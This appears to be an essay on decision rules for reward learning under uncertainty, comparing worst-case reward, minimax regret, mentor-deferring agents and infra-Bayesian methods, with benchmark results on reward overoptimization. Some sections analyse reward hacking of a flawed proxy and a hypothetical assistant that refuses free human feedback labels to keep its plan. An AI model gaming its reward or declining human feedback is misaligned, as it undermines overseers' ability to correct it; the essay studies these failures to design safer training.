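The experiments used a policy with half a billion parameters. The proxy reward model had about 184 million parameters, and the researchers fine-tuned it on 20,000 pairs of responses that a separate gold model had labeled. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of new pairs. Each method trained the policy for 300 updates, with five random seeds and no KL penalty. The table shows each method's highest gold reward, measured as an improvement over the initial policy. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is an older standard method that trains a second network to predict rewards.

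| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at that point | KL divergence at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret, soft bonus, growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| Worst-case regret, hard bonus | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Variance-penalty rule | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| Dai and colleagues' method | 0.96 | 2.83 | 42.2 |
| Ensemble mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
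| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

Worst-case reward did much worse than training with no safeguard, which supports the criticism that it is too cautious. The evidence for regret is more mixed. The hard version of the regret method easily beat worst-case reward but did worse than both GRPO and PPO, so switching from reward to regret wasn't enough to improve on ordinary training. In the ablations, the soft bonus and the growing budget each helped. The worst-case-reward method had a fixed budget, so part of the gap between 1.43 and 0.79 may come from the budget rather than the switch to regret.

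The comparison favors the regret method in other ways too. Wang and colleagues tuned its settings using the gold model on validation prompts, and they describe no similar tuning for the other methods. The ensembles consisted of five small models of different types, which may have been less accurate than the single proxy. Earlier experiments had favored Dai and colleagues' method and the variance-penalty rule, so their results here may not carry over to other settings. And because no method used a KL penalty, the most familiar safeguard, the benchmark can't show whether the regret method beats it.

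How much the correction helped also depended on the proxy's accuracy. Wang and colleagues repeated the benchmark with two other reward models, one that agreed with the gold model 73.6% of the time and one that agreed 95.2% of the time. Overoptimization was strongest with the less accurate model. All the methods produced similar results with the more accurate one, since there was little error to correct.

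*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) supports using regret rather than average reward, but it doesn't show that regret is better than worst-case reward, and its uncertainty is about the environment rather than a learned reward. It studies agents that learn to pursue a proxy goal because the proxy and the intended goal reward similar behavior in training. The paper proves that this can happen when training approximately maximizes average reward over environments, but not when it approximately minimizes the largest expected regret. A rare environment where the two goals conflict barely affects the average, but an agent that pursues the wrong goal there has a large regret. In grid worlds, regret-based training was more robust to this failure than training on random environments, although it didn't always find the policy with the smallest regret.

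### A third option can reverse a choice

A drawback of minimax regret, which maxmin doesn't share, is that adding a response the agent doesn't pick can change its choice between the others. Suppose one reward model scores response A at 5 and response B at 3, and another scores them at 0 and 3. The largest regret is 3 for A and 2 for B, so the agent picks B. Now add response C, which the first model scores at 8 and the second at −9. Under the first model, the regrets become 3 for A and 5 for B. Under the second, they are still 3 and 0. The largest regret is now 3 for A, 5 for B and 12 for C, so the agent picks A.

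This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that an option nobody chooses shouldn't affect the choice among the others. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives another example and notes that such reversals never happen under maxmin, because each option's worst case stays the same whatever else is available.

Pairwise comparisons by largest regret can form a cycle. Suppose three reward models score response X at 0, 0 and 0, response Y at 2, −1 and −1, and response Z at 1, 1 and −2. Then Y beats X, Z beats Y, and X beats Z. In each comparison, the winner's largest regret is 1 and the loser's is 2.

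Adding an option that isn't chosen can reverse the choice among the others only if the new option is strictly the best under at least one plausible reward function. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) includes this condition among its axioms for a version of minimax regret. But a response that one reward model wildly overrates easily meets the condition, so it can change which ordinary response an agent gives even when the agent avoids the overrated one.

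Someone could manipulate a minimax-regret choice by adding options. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is the unique best in at least one scenario, adding a suitable new option can make the original one the minimax-regret choice. They have in mind firms that submit projects to a public planner, but the same could happen when several agents propose answers for a system to select from. Measuring regret against the median option instead of the best one makes this manipulation harder.

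They also prove that, with at least three options, any continuous rule based on regrets that avoids these reversals amounts to minimizing expected cost under some probability distribution. An agent that uses regret must therefore either let its preferences depend on which options are available or go back to expected value. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats the reversals as behavioral evidence of ambiguity. An agent that trusts a single probability distribution has no reversals, since minimizing its expected regret is the same as maximizing its expected reward.

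### Nehring's case for robustness

Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, argues that a rational choice under ambiguity should depend on which options are available. On this view, an agent should respond to ambiguity by seeking robustness, meaning a choice that properly accounts for every reasonable set of probabilities, rather than by avoiding ambiguity as such.

The main example is a version of Pascal's wager with many jealous gods:

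| | The chosen faith's god exists | Another god exists | No god exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular life | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Life in one faith | 9 | −11 | −1 |

The person choosing has no idea which god exists, if any. Any single faith looks attractive, since it risks 1 point for a chance to gain 19. But with 30 faiths and nothing to favor one over another, picking one is as arbitrary as drawing lots. Drawing lots gives an average of −11 + 20/30, or about −10.3, if one of the gods exists, and −1 if none does. A secular life is better in both cases, so Nehring concludes that it is the right choice. If a government bans all the faiths but one, however, the argument no longer applies, because the person no longer has to pick arbitrarily.

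Minimax regret follows the same pattern. With one faith available, the largest regret is 19 for a secular life and 1 for the faith, so minimax regret selects the faith. With all 30 available, the largest regret is 19 for a secular life and 20 for any one faith, so it selects a secular life. Maxmin selects a secular life in both situations.

Nehring's defense is that consistency makes sense for judgments about which option is better. If an apple is better than a pear, adding a mango to the basket doesn't change that. But an agent under ambiguity has no further judgments of this kind to use. It can only pick the option with the most even support in the set it faces, and that can depend on what else is in the set. Nehring shows that maxmin results from responding to ambiguity while still insisting on consistency, and so calls ambiguity aversion "semi-rational". Nehring also considers maxmin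 not very robust, because it puts all the weight on one extreme set of probabilities.

Nehring advocates a different rule from minimax regret. It rescales expected utility under each extreme set of probabilities so that the worst undominated option gets 0 and the best gets 1, then picks the option whose lowest rescaled value is highest. When neither of two options is better under every reasonable set of probabilities, the rule always gives each a 50% chance. It therefore agrees with worst-case reward in the example with learned rewards of 1 and 0. Nehring would reply that if the 1-point lead is good evidence, the agent should use it to narrow the set of reasonable probabilities.

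The argument is convincing for the wager, where the problem fixes the 30 faiths. It is less convincing for a language model in training, whose options are often a random sample of 16 responses. Letting the choice depend on which responses were sampled adds the kind of arbitrariness that robustness was supposed to remove.

### How large should the plausible set be?

Anderson and Zachary show that, under either standard, only a few of the included scenarios may matter. If planners choose n continuous quantities and certain convexity conditions hold, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the minimax decision, however many are on the list. Adding or removing one of these few scenarios can change the plan.

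Their remedy is to restrict the probabilities without fixing them. Planners define a few core scenarios and require each extreme variant to be no more likely than its core scenario. For example, if a response scores 5 under an ordinary reward function and 1 under an extreme variant of it, the worst case becomes the average of the two, 3, instead of 1. Ellsberg's weighted rule similarly softens the worst case.

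*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) avoids a sharp boundary by giving each probability distribution a weight and multiplying its regret by that weight. With reward models, this can reduce the influence of a suspiciously high score. If three models score A at 4, 4 and 4, and B at 9, 5 and 1, halving the first model's weight lowers A's largest regret from 5 to 2.5. B's largest regret is still 3, so the agent now picks A.

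To estimate the size of the set, Wang and colleagues sample responses from the initial policy, measure how much the proxy and a stronger reward model disagree about them, and use the result as a first guess for the budget. This is sensible if the stronger model is accurate, but any error the two models share makes the budget too small. The initial policy may also never produce the responses that the proxy scores least accurately.

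Misjudging the size of the budget matters less when minimizing worst-case regret than when maximizing worst-case reward, at least with two responses. Suppose the learned rewards are 1 and 0. Maximizing worst-case reward gives the better-scored response all the probability if the budget is just under 1, but only half if it is just over 1. Minimizing worst-case regret reduces that response's share gradually, from 100% at a budget of 1 to 75% at 2 and 62.5% at 4. Since developers can rarely estimate the budget precisely, this is a good reason to prefer regret.

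Developers can also use regret to decide whether to narrow the set of possible reward functions. In Regan and Boutilier's method, the system asks a user whether the reward for a certain action in a certain state is at least some number, and each answer rules out part of the set. The largest regret is the most reward the policy could lose because of the remaining uncertainty, so developers can stop the questions when it is small enough.

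Nehring doubts that people can find the right set by introspection, and suggests choosing it partly by the decisions it leads to. A larger set protects against more errors but leaves the agent undecided more often. A developer would therefore try several sizes and check whether the resulting behavior is acceptable, much as developers already do with the weight β of the KL penalty.

### When a safe default exists

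Suppose a system can decline a request, which is known to be worth 0, or try something new, which is worth anywhere from −10 to 11. Under maxmin, the system declines. If it instead tries the new action with probability q, its regret is 11(1 − q) if the action is worth 11 and 10q if it is worth −10. The maximum regret is smallest when these are equal, at q = 11/21, so under minimax regret the system tries the new action about 52% of the time.

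Regret may be a reasonable standard if −10 represents a wasted hour. If it represents a deleted database, regret is the wrong standard, because it counts a missed gain as heavily as an equal loss. Worst-case reward is better when the default is acceptable under every plausible reward function and losses are much harder to undo than missed gains. The high end of the range also deserves suspicion, since overrated responses are the reason for having a safeguard. Without a good default, worst-case reward loses most of its appeal. In the example with the detailed and brief answers, the harsher model scores both near −10, so the cautious choice offers almost no protection.

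Xu and colleagues' method, PET, offers a compromise. It maximizes the worst-case gain over the reference policy, which is the same as minimizing the largest regret when the reference policy is the only rival. Adding a third option then can't reverse the ranking of two others, and the chosen policy does at least as well as the reference policy under every reward function in the set. But PET can still be too cautious. If the reference policy always gives the brief answer, the chosen policy does too, giving up a possible gain of 7 points to avoid a possible loss of 0.1. A developer could fix this by accepting a small worst-case loss in exchange for a large likely gain.

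The default also has to stay safe when training continues. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on fixed preference data with different values of β, then continued training it online against three reward models. A higher β keeps the policy closer to the reference policy, so in theory it should reduce later reward hacking. But the paper's measure of hacking rose with every increase in β. Some of the gap may come from a mismatch, since the reward models had learned from general preference data while the true reward was accuracy on grade-school math problems. Still, the result suggests that early caution doesn't guarantee safe behavior later.

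Other evidence favors caution. *From Curiosity to Caution* proves that its penalty improves on ordinary best-of-n selection, but only in a setting it describes as a simplified abstraction and not a realistic model of language. In its tests on hard problems, familiar answers were a good default, which is when worst-case reward should do well.

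## Learning, planning over time and accepting human feedback

A system that keeps receiving human feedback has to revise its worst case as it learns. The most serious objection to ambiguity aversion is that this revision can lead an agent to abandon its plan after learning something true and relevant. If the agent foresees this, it may give up reward to avoid free information. An agent that maximizes expected utility under a single prior does neither.

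### A plan the agent won't carry out

Ellsberg's three-color urn illustrates the problem. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A maxmin agent prefers a bet on black or yellow, which wins with probability 2/3, to a bet on red or yellow, which might win with a probability of only 1/3.

Now suppose someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent wins. If it isn't, the agent has to bet on black or red. At the outset, planning to bet on black amounts to betting on black or yellow, so it is the better plan.

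When the agent hears that the ball isn't yellow, the usual way to update its plausible set is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution separately. If a distribution gave black probability b, its probability of red becomes (1/3)/(1/3 + b). Since b could be anything from 0 to 2/3, the probability of red now ranges from 1/3 to 1, and the probability of black from 0 to 2/3.

| Plan | Worst case at the outset | Worst case after "not yellow" |
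|---|---|---|
| Bet on black unless the ball is yellow | 2/3 | 0 |
| Bet on red unless the ball is yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The agent therefore switches to red. Its original plan was safe because fewer black balls meant more yellow ones, and the news removes that hedge.

Machina and Siniscalchi let the agent leave at the start in exchange for an even chance of winning. An agent that expects to keep its plan refuses, because the plan's worst case is a 2/3 chance of winning. After hearing the news, it switches to a plan that it had valued at only 1/3. An agent that foresees the switch takes the even chance. If it could make the same bet without hearing the news, it would keep the worst case of 2/3, so it would give up as much as 1/3 in winning probability to stay uninformed.

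Changing the updating rule doesn't solve the problem in general. One alternative rule keeps only the distributions that gave the news the highest probability. Here that leaves a single distribution, with 60 black balls and no yellow ones, so the agent sticks with black. But if yellow pays nothing, the agent starts out preferring red to black, because red's worst case is 1/3 and black's is 0. After the news, the same rule makes it switch to black. Machina and Siniscalchi note that such examples exist for every updating rule.

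### A label on the reward

The urn has a parallel in human feedback. Suppose an assistant earns 1 point for satisfying a user. A reliable count shows that a third of users want only a brief answer. The rest either want a detailed answer or are happy with both, in an unknown proportion. A detailed answer earns 2/3 of a point on average and a brief one might earn only 1/3, so the assistant plans to give a detailed answer. A person then offers a free label showing whether this user is happy with both. If the label is "no", the assistant will switch to a brief answer. If it foresees this, it will refuse the label and would give up as much as 1/3 of a point to avoid it.

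For this to happen, the label has to split a group whose total size the assistant knows. The assistant has to recalculate its worst case after the label and be unable to commit to its first plan. It also has to foresee that it will switch plans and have some control over whether the label arrives. In ordinary RLHF, the policy lacks this control because developers decide which comparisons to collect.

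The condition about group size also fails for an agent that has a set of reward functions but no information about their probabilities. If a label rules out some of the functions, choosing the action with the best worst case after each possible label also gives the best worst case overall, so the agent has no reason to refuse the label.

Noisy labels cause a different problem, because this agent may learn nothing from them. Suppose there are two plausible reward functions, and a person's label points to the right one 90% of the time. If the agent starts with every probability from 0 to 1 that the first function is right, and updates each by Bayes' rule, it will still have every probability from 0 to 1 after a million labels. The confidence sets of Zhu and colleagues avoid this by dropping reward functions that fit the labels badly.

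### Which requirement to give up

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, conclude from problems like these that Ellsberg's choices are a mistake. They consider choices rational if the person would still stand by them after seeing an analysis of them. An earlier draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), argues that every way of handling the broken plan fails this test.

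An agent that doesn't foresee its switch might plan to bet on black and pay a small fee for a version of the bet that includes the news. It then bets on red, so it has paid for a result it could have had for free. An agent that does foresee the switch refuses the information, which a statistician should consider a flaw.

The agent could also force itself to keep its plans, but then money it has already spent affects its later choices. Suppose a correct bet pays 10, and the agent can first pay 3 to make yellow pay 10 as well. The agent pays, because betting on black then guarantees an average of 6.67 − 3 = 3.67, compared with 3.33 for betting on red without paying. If it then learns that the ball isn't yellow, it must still bet on black to keep its plan. If the price is 4 instead, the agent doesn't pay, and it bets on red after the same news, even though the two situations now differ only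 in whether it paid earlier.

Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed updating rules that keep an agent to its plan. In the case where the agent pays 3, their approach discards every distribution with fewer than 15 black balls, because those would make the agent switch plans. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that beliefs should change because of facts, not because of what the agent had hoped to win.

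Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that a theory can have any two of three attractive features: agents may hold any attitude to ambiguity, they judge each choice only by what may still happen, and they always keep their plans. Ellsberg's choices rule out all three together. On this view, Al-Najjar and Weinstein have stated a preference about which feature to give up, not a requirement of rationality.

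Siniscalchi also argues that the agent refuses news to keep control over a later choice, not because it dislikes information. An agent that can commit to a plan never loses from information, because it can plan to ignore it. In a variation on the urn, an agent without the news chooses between a bet that wins on black and one that wins on red or yellow, so the best chance it can guarantee is 1/3. If it will learn whether the ball is yellow, it can plan to bet on black if the ball isn't yellow and take a sure win if it is, which guarantees 2/3. An agent that can't commit to this plan will bet on red once it learns the ball isn't yellow, so it gains nothing from the news.

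Siniscalchi shares some of the doubts about Hanany and Klibanoff's approach. In one example, an urn has 30 red balls and at most 30 black ones. After learning that the drawn ball isn't yellow, an agent using their rule may treat red and black as having known, equal odds when yellow would have paid 1, but unknown odds when yellow would have paid 0. That is odd if ambiguity is supposed to depend on information.

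The two sides also disagree about why people make Ellsberg's choices. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people carry over a habit from situations where someone else can rig the odds. Siniscalchi finds it hard to believe that most subjects, across several countries and age groups, are making this error. Nehring agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that existing models don't show these choices to be rational.

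Siniscalchi's reply is more useful for designing AI systems than for judging people, because a developer can make a program follow a stored plan. But the plan has to cover every label that might arrive, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein point out that this can take far more computation than choosing after a label arrives. A simpler design doesn't let the system decide whether people may label its responses.

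### Rectangular sets and their cost

Another solution is to change the plausible set. *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) proves that an agent that satisfies the maxmin axioms at every stage keeps its plans if and only if its set is rectangular and it updates each distribution by Bayes' rule. A set is rectangular over time if any plausible probability for the next piece of news can be combined with any plausible probabilities for what follows.

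In the urn example, the agent next learns whether the ball is yellow. The probability that it isn't yellow lies between 1/3 and 1, and so does the probability that it is red given that it isn't yellow. In the original set, the product of these two probabilities is always 1/3, because the agent knows that 30 of the 90 balls are red. The rectangular set allows every combination, so the overall probability of red ranges from 1/9 to 1. The worst-case probability of black or yellow falls from 2/3 to 0, while that of red or yellow stays at 1/3. The agent plans to bet on red from the start, keeps its plan, and has no reason to avoid the news. But it plans as if every ball might be red, although it knows that two-thirds of them aren't.

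Epstein and Schneider use a milder example in which the probability of black lies between 1/6 and 1/2. The worst case for black or yellow falls from 2/3 to 4/9, below the 1/2 for red or yellow. They accept that requiring an agent to keep its plans may be wrong for this urn, but they consider the requirement natural when the agent's beliefs are about one step at a time, such as when it is unsure of the odds of each move in a random walk. Many robust MDPs have this form. Ho and colleagues also cite a 2024 result that rectangular sets are essentially the only ones that let an agent solve the problem by working backward, whatever the rewards.

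Whether a set is rectangular also depends on what the agent will learn and when. Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that the original set for the urn is rectangular if the agent learns whether the ball is red, the color whose proportion is known, but not if it learns whether the ball is yellow. Developers applying this solution to human feedback would have to know in advance which questions people will answer, and in what order, to avoid making the set needlessly large.

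### What the same label is worth to different agents

Bayesian agents never need to refuse a free label, whether or not they are averse to risk, because they can ignore it. But they may be willing to pay different amounts for it. Suppose a new response is worth 3 or −1, with equal probability, and a label would reveal which before the agent chooses between it and a familiar response. The risk-averse agent has the utility function −exp(−r), and the maxmin agent has no information about the odds. The table shows the most each would pay, in points of reward:

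| Agent | Familiar response worth 0 | Familiar response worth 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral Bayesian | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Risk-averse Bayesian | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Maxmin | 0 | 0 |

If the familiar response is worth 0, the risk-neutral agent would try the new one even without a label, so the label's only benefit is to avoid a possible loss of 1. The risk-averse agent wouldn't try the new response without a label, so the label lets it pursue a possible gain of 3 without risking the loss. If the familiar response is worth 1.2, both agents would choose the familiar response without a label. The label then offers an even chance of gaining 1.8, which is worth less to the risk-averse agent.

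In either case, the maxmin agent wouldn't refuse free feedback but would pay nothing for it, because at worst the label confirms that the familiar response is better. Unwillingness to pay for feedback is probably a more common problem than refusing information, because it doesn't require the special structure of Ellsberg's urn.

Agents may also care about when they learn something they can't act on. Strzalecki (2013), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Recursive Models of Ambiguity Aversion*, proves that, in a broad class of models with standard discounting, only maxmin agents and expected-utility maximizers are always indifferent to this timing. Many other ambiguity-averse agents, including those with multiplier preferences, prefer to learn early. Such an agent might therefore give up reward for feedback that can't improve its choices.

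### An agent that defers to a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that plans for the worst case and gets help from someone who knows more. The agent starts with a prior over a countable class of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards, and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step it takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 95%. It then finds the policy whose lowest expected return across these models is highest. A higher threshold makes the agent more pessimistic.

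Because such an agent rarely tries anything new, Cohen and Hutter add a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent defers, letting the mentor choose the next action. For example, if the mentor's value is 0.7, the agent's is 0.4, and the margin is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, the agent defers 15% of the time. It also defers whenever its worst-case value is zero.

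Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's long-run performance approaches or exceeds the mentor's, while the probability of deferring falls to zero. They also prove that developers can choose the class of models and the level of pessimism so that, with a probability as close to 1 as they like, the agent never causes a given kind of event unless the mentor has caused one first. The developers don't have to describe the event to the agent, or even think of it, but they do have to assume a limit on how complex it is.

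The agent's performance can catch up because its set of plausible world-models changes with the evidence. If the true world-model has a positive prior probability, the top models' predictions all converge to the truth for the behavior the agent observes. The worst case among them also converges, so the agent becomes less cautious about familiar behavior without anyone lowering its pessimism. The agent also can't protect a plan by refusing help, because a separate rule decides when the mentor takes over.

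These results require the agent's model classes to include the true world and the mentor's true policy. The rewards the agent observes must also stay above some positive minimum. The general form of the agent can't be run in practice, because computing its beliefs would take too long.

A further limit applies to reward models because the theorems treat the observed reward as the goal. If a flawed reward model supplies that reward, the agent will learn to earn the flawed reward. The safety result could still prevent a kind of reward hacking that has never happened before, but not one with a precedent. For example, Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models overrated lists, which were already common in ordinary answers.

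### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism, developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, avoids the realizability assumption by making each hypothesis a set of probability distributions. Such a set can describe some regularities in the world and leave the rest unspecified. The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility over the set.

Its updating rule also prevents the broken plan. In outline, for each distribution, the agent keeps the probabilities of the outcomes that are still possible, without rescaling them to add up to one. It also keeps a constant for each distribution, equal to what it would have earned, on average, from the outcomes that the news ruled out.

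In the urn, after the agent hears that the ball isn't yellow, red keeps its weight of 1/3 and black keeps b. If yellow would have paid 1, the constant is yellow's old probability, 2/3 − b. A bet on black is then worth b + (2/3 − b) = 2/3 under every distribution. A bet on red is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − b), which is 1/3 in the worst case. The bets had the same values before the news, so the agent sticks with black. The full rule also rescales the results, but this doesn't change their order. If yellow would have paid nothing, the constant is zero and the agent bets on red, again as it had planned.

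So infra-Bayesianism keeps the agent's plans and its attitude to ambiguity but gives up the third feature on Siniscalchi's list, because what the agent would have earned on yellow still affects its choice after it learns the ball isn't yellow. Al-Najjar and Weinstein would object to this as they did to Hanany and Klibanoff's approach, although here the agent doesn't discard any distributions.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies how quickly such an agent can learn. In each round the agent picks an option, and an adversary picks the distribution of outcomes from a set that belongs to that option. The agent doesn't know these sets at first. Its regret is the gap between the reward it gets and the best worst-case average it could have guaranteed if it had known them. For a class of linear problems, the total regret of Kosoy's algorithm grows roughly with the square root of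 the number of rounds, so the average regret per round falls toward zero. Kosoy proves a separate regret bound for cases where the best option leads by a clear margin.

These bounds limit regret but not computing time, which is the subject of *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026).

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tested small versions of these agents on problems where one option may be a trap. When most worlds were risky and the Bayesian agent had the correct prior, the two kinds of agent behaved almost identically. With a wrong prior, the Bayesian agent did worse, and Thompson sampling (choosing at random according to its beliefs) helped it only slightly. In relatively safe worlds, however, the infra-Bayesian agent had much higher regret, which shows that a worst-case rule is a poor choice when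 traps are rare.

### Optimism when people can answer

Theorists often recommend optimism when an agent can ask for feedback on what it tries, because optimism encourages exploration, which pessimism discourages. Cohen and Hutter based their pessimistic agent on an earlier optimistic one, which chose the policy for which some plausible model predicted the best result.

Changing one sign can be enough to make a pessimistic reward learner optimistic. Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic learner subtracts a penalty for responses unlike those people have compared, and an optimistic learner adds the same amount. Suppose both learners estimate that a familiar response has a reward between 1.8 and 2.2, and a novel one between −0.5 and 3.5. The pessimistic learner picks the familiar response, and further labels on it add little information about the novel one. If the novel response is really worth 3,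 the learner may lose about 1 point per round indefinitely. The optimistic learner picks the novel response, gets a label, and narrows the range for that response.

The optimist picks the response with the highest upper end, which is at least as high as the true reward of the best response. Its loss is therefore at most the width of the picked response's interval. Labels on that response shrink the interval, so large losses can't continue. A pessimist's loss is at most the width of the best response's interval, as before, but that interval may never shrink, because the pessimist may never collect labels on the best response.

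Optimism also helps correct errors that all the reward models share. If every model overrates a response, an optimistic learner is likely to pick it, and a person's label can then reveal the mistake. A response that every model underrates is harder to find, because its low score and the models' agreement keep it from being shown to a person.

Optimism is suitable only when trying a response does little harm. A person who compares two drafts can reject a bad one, but an agent that deletes a database to test whether doing so is safe may be unable to restore it. Developers can therefore be optimistic when they choose which responses people should judge, and pessimistic when they choose what the system will do. Liu and colleagues' *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* similarly selects comparisons for the information they provide, then trains a pessimistic policy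 on the results.
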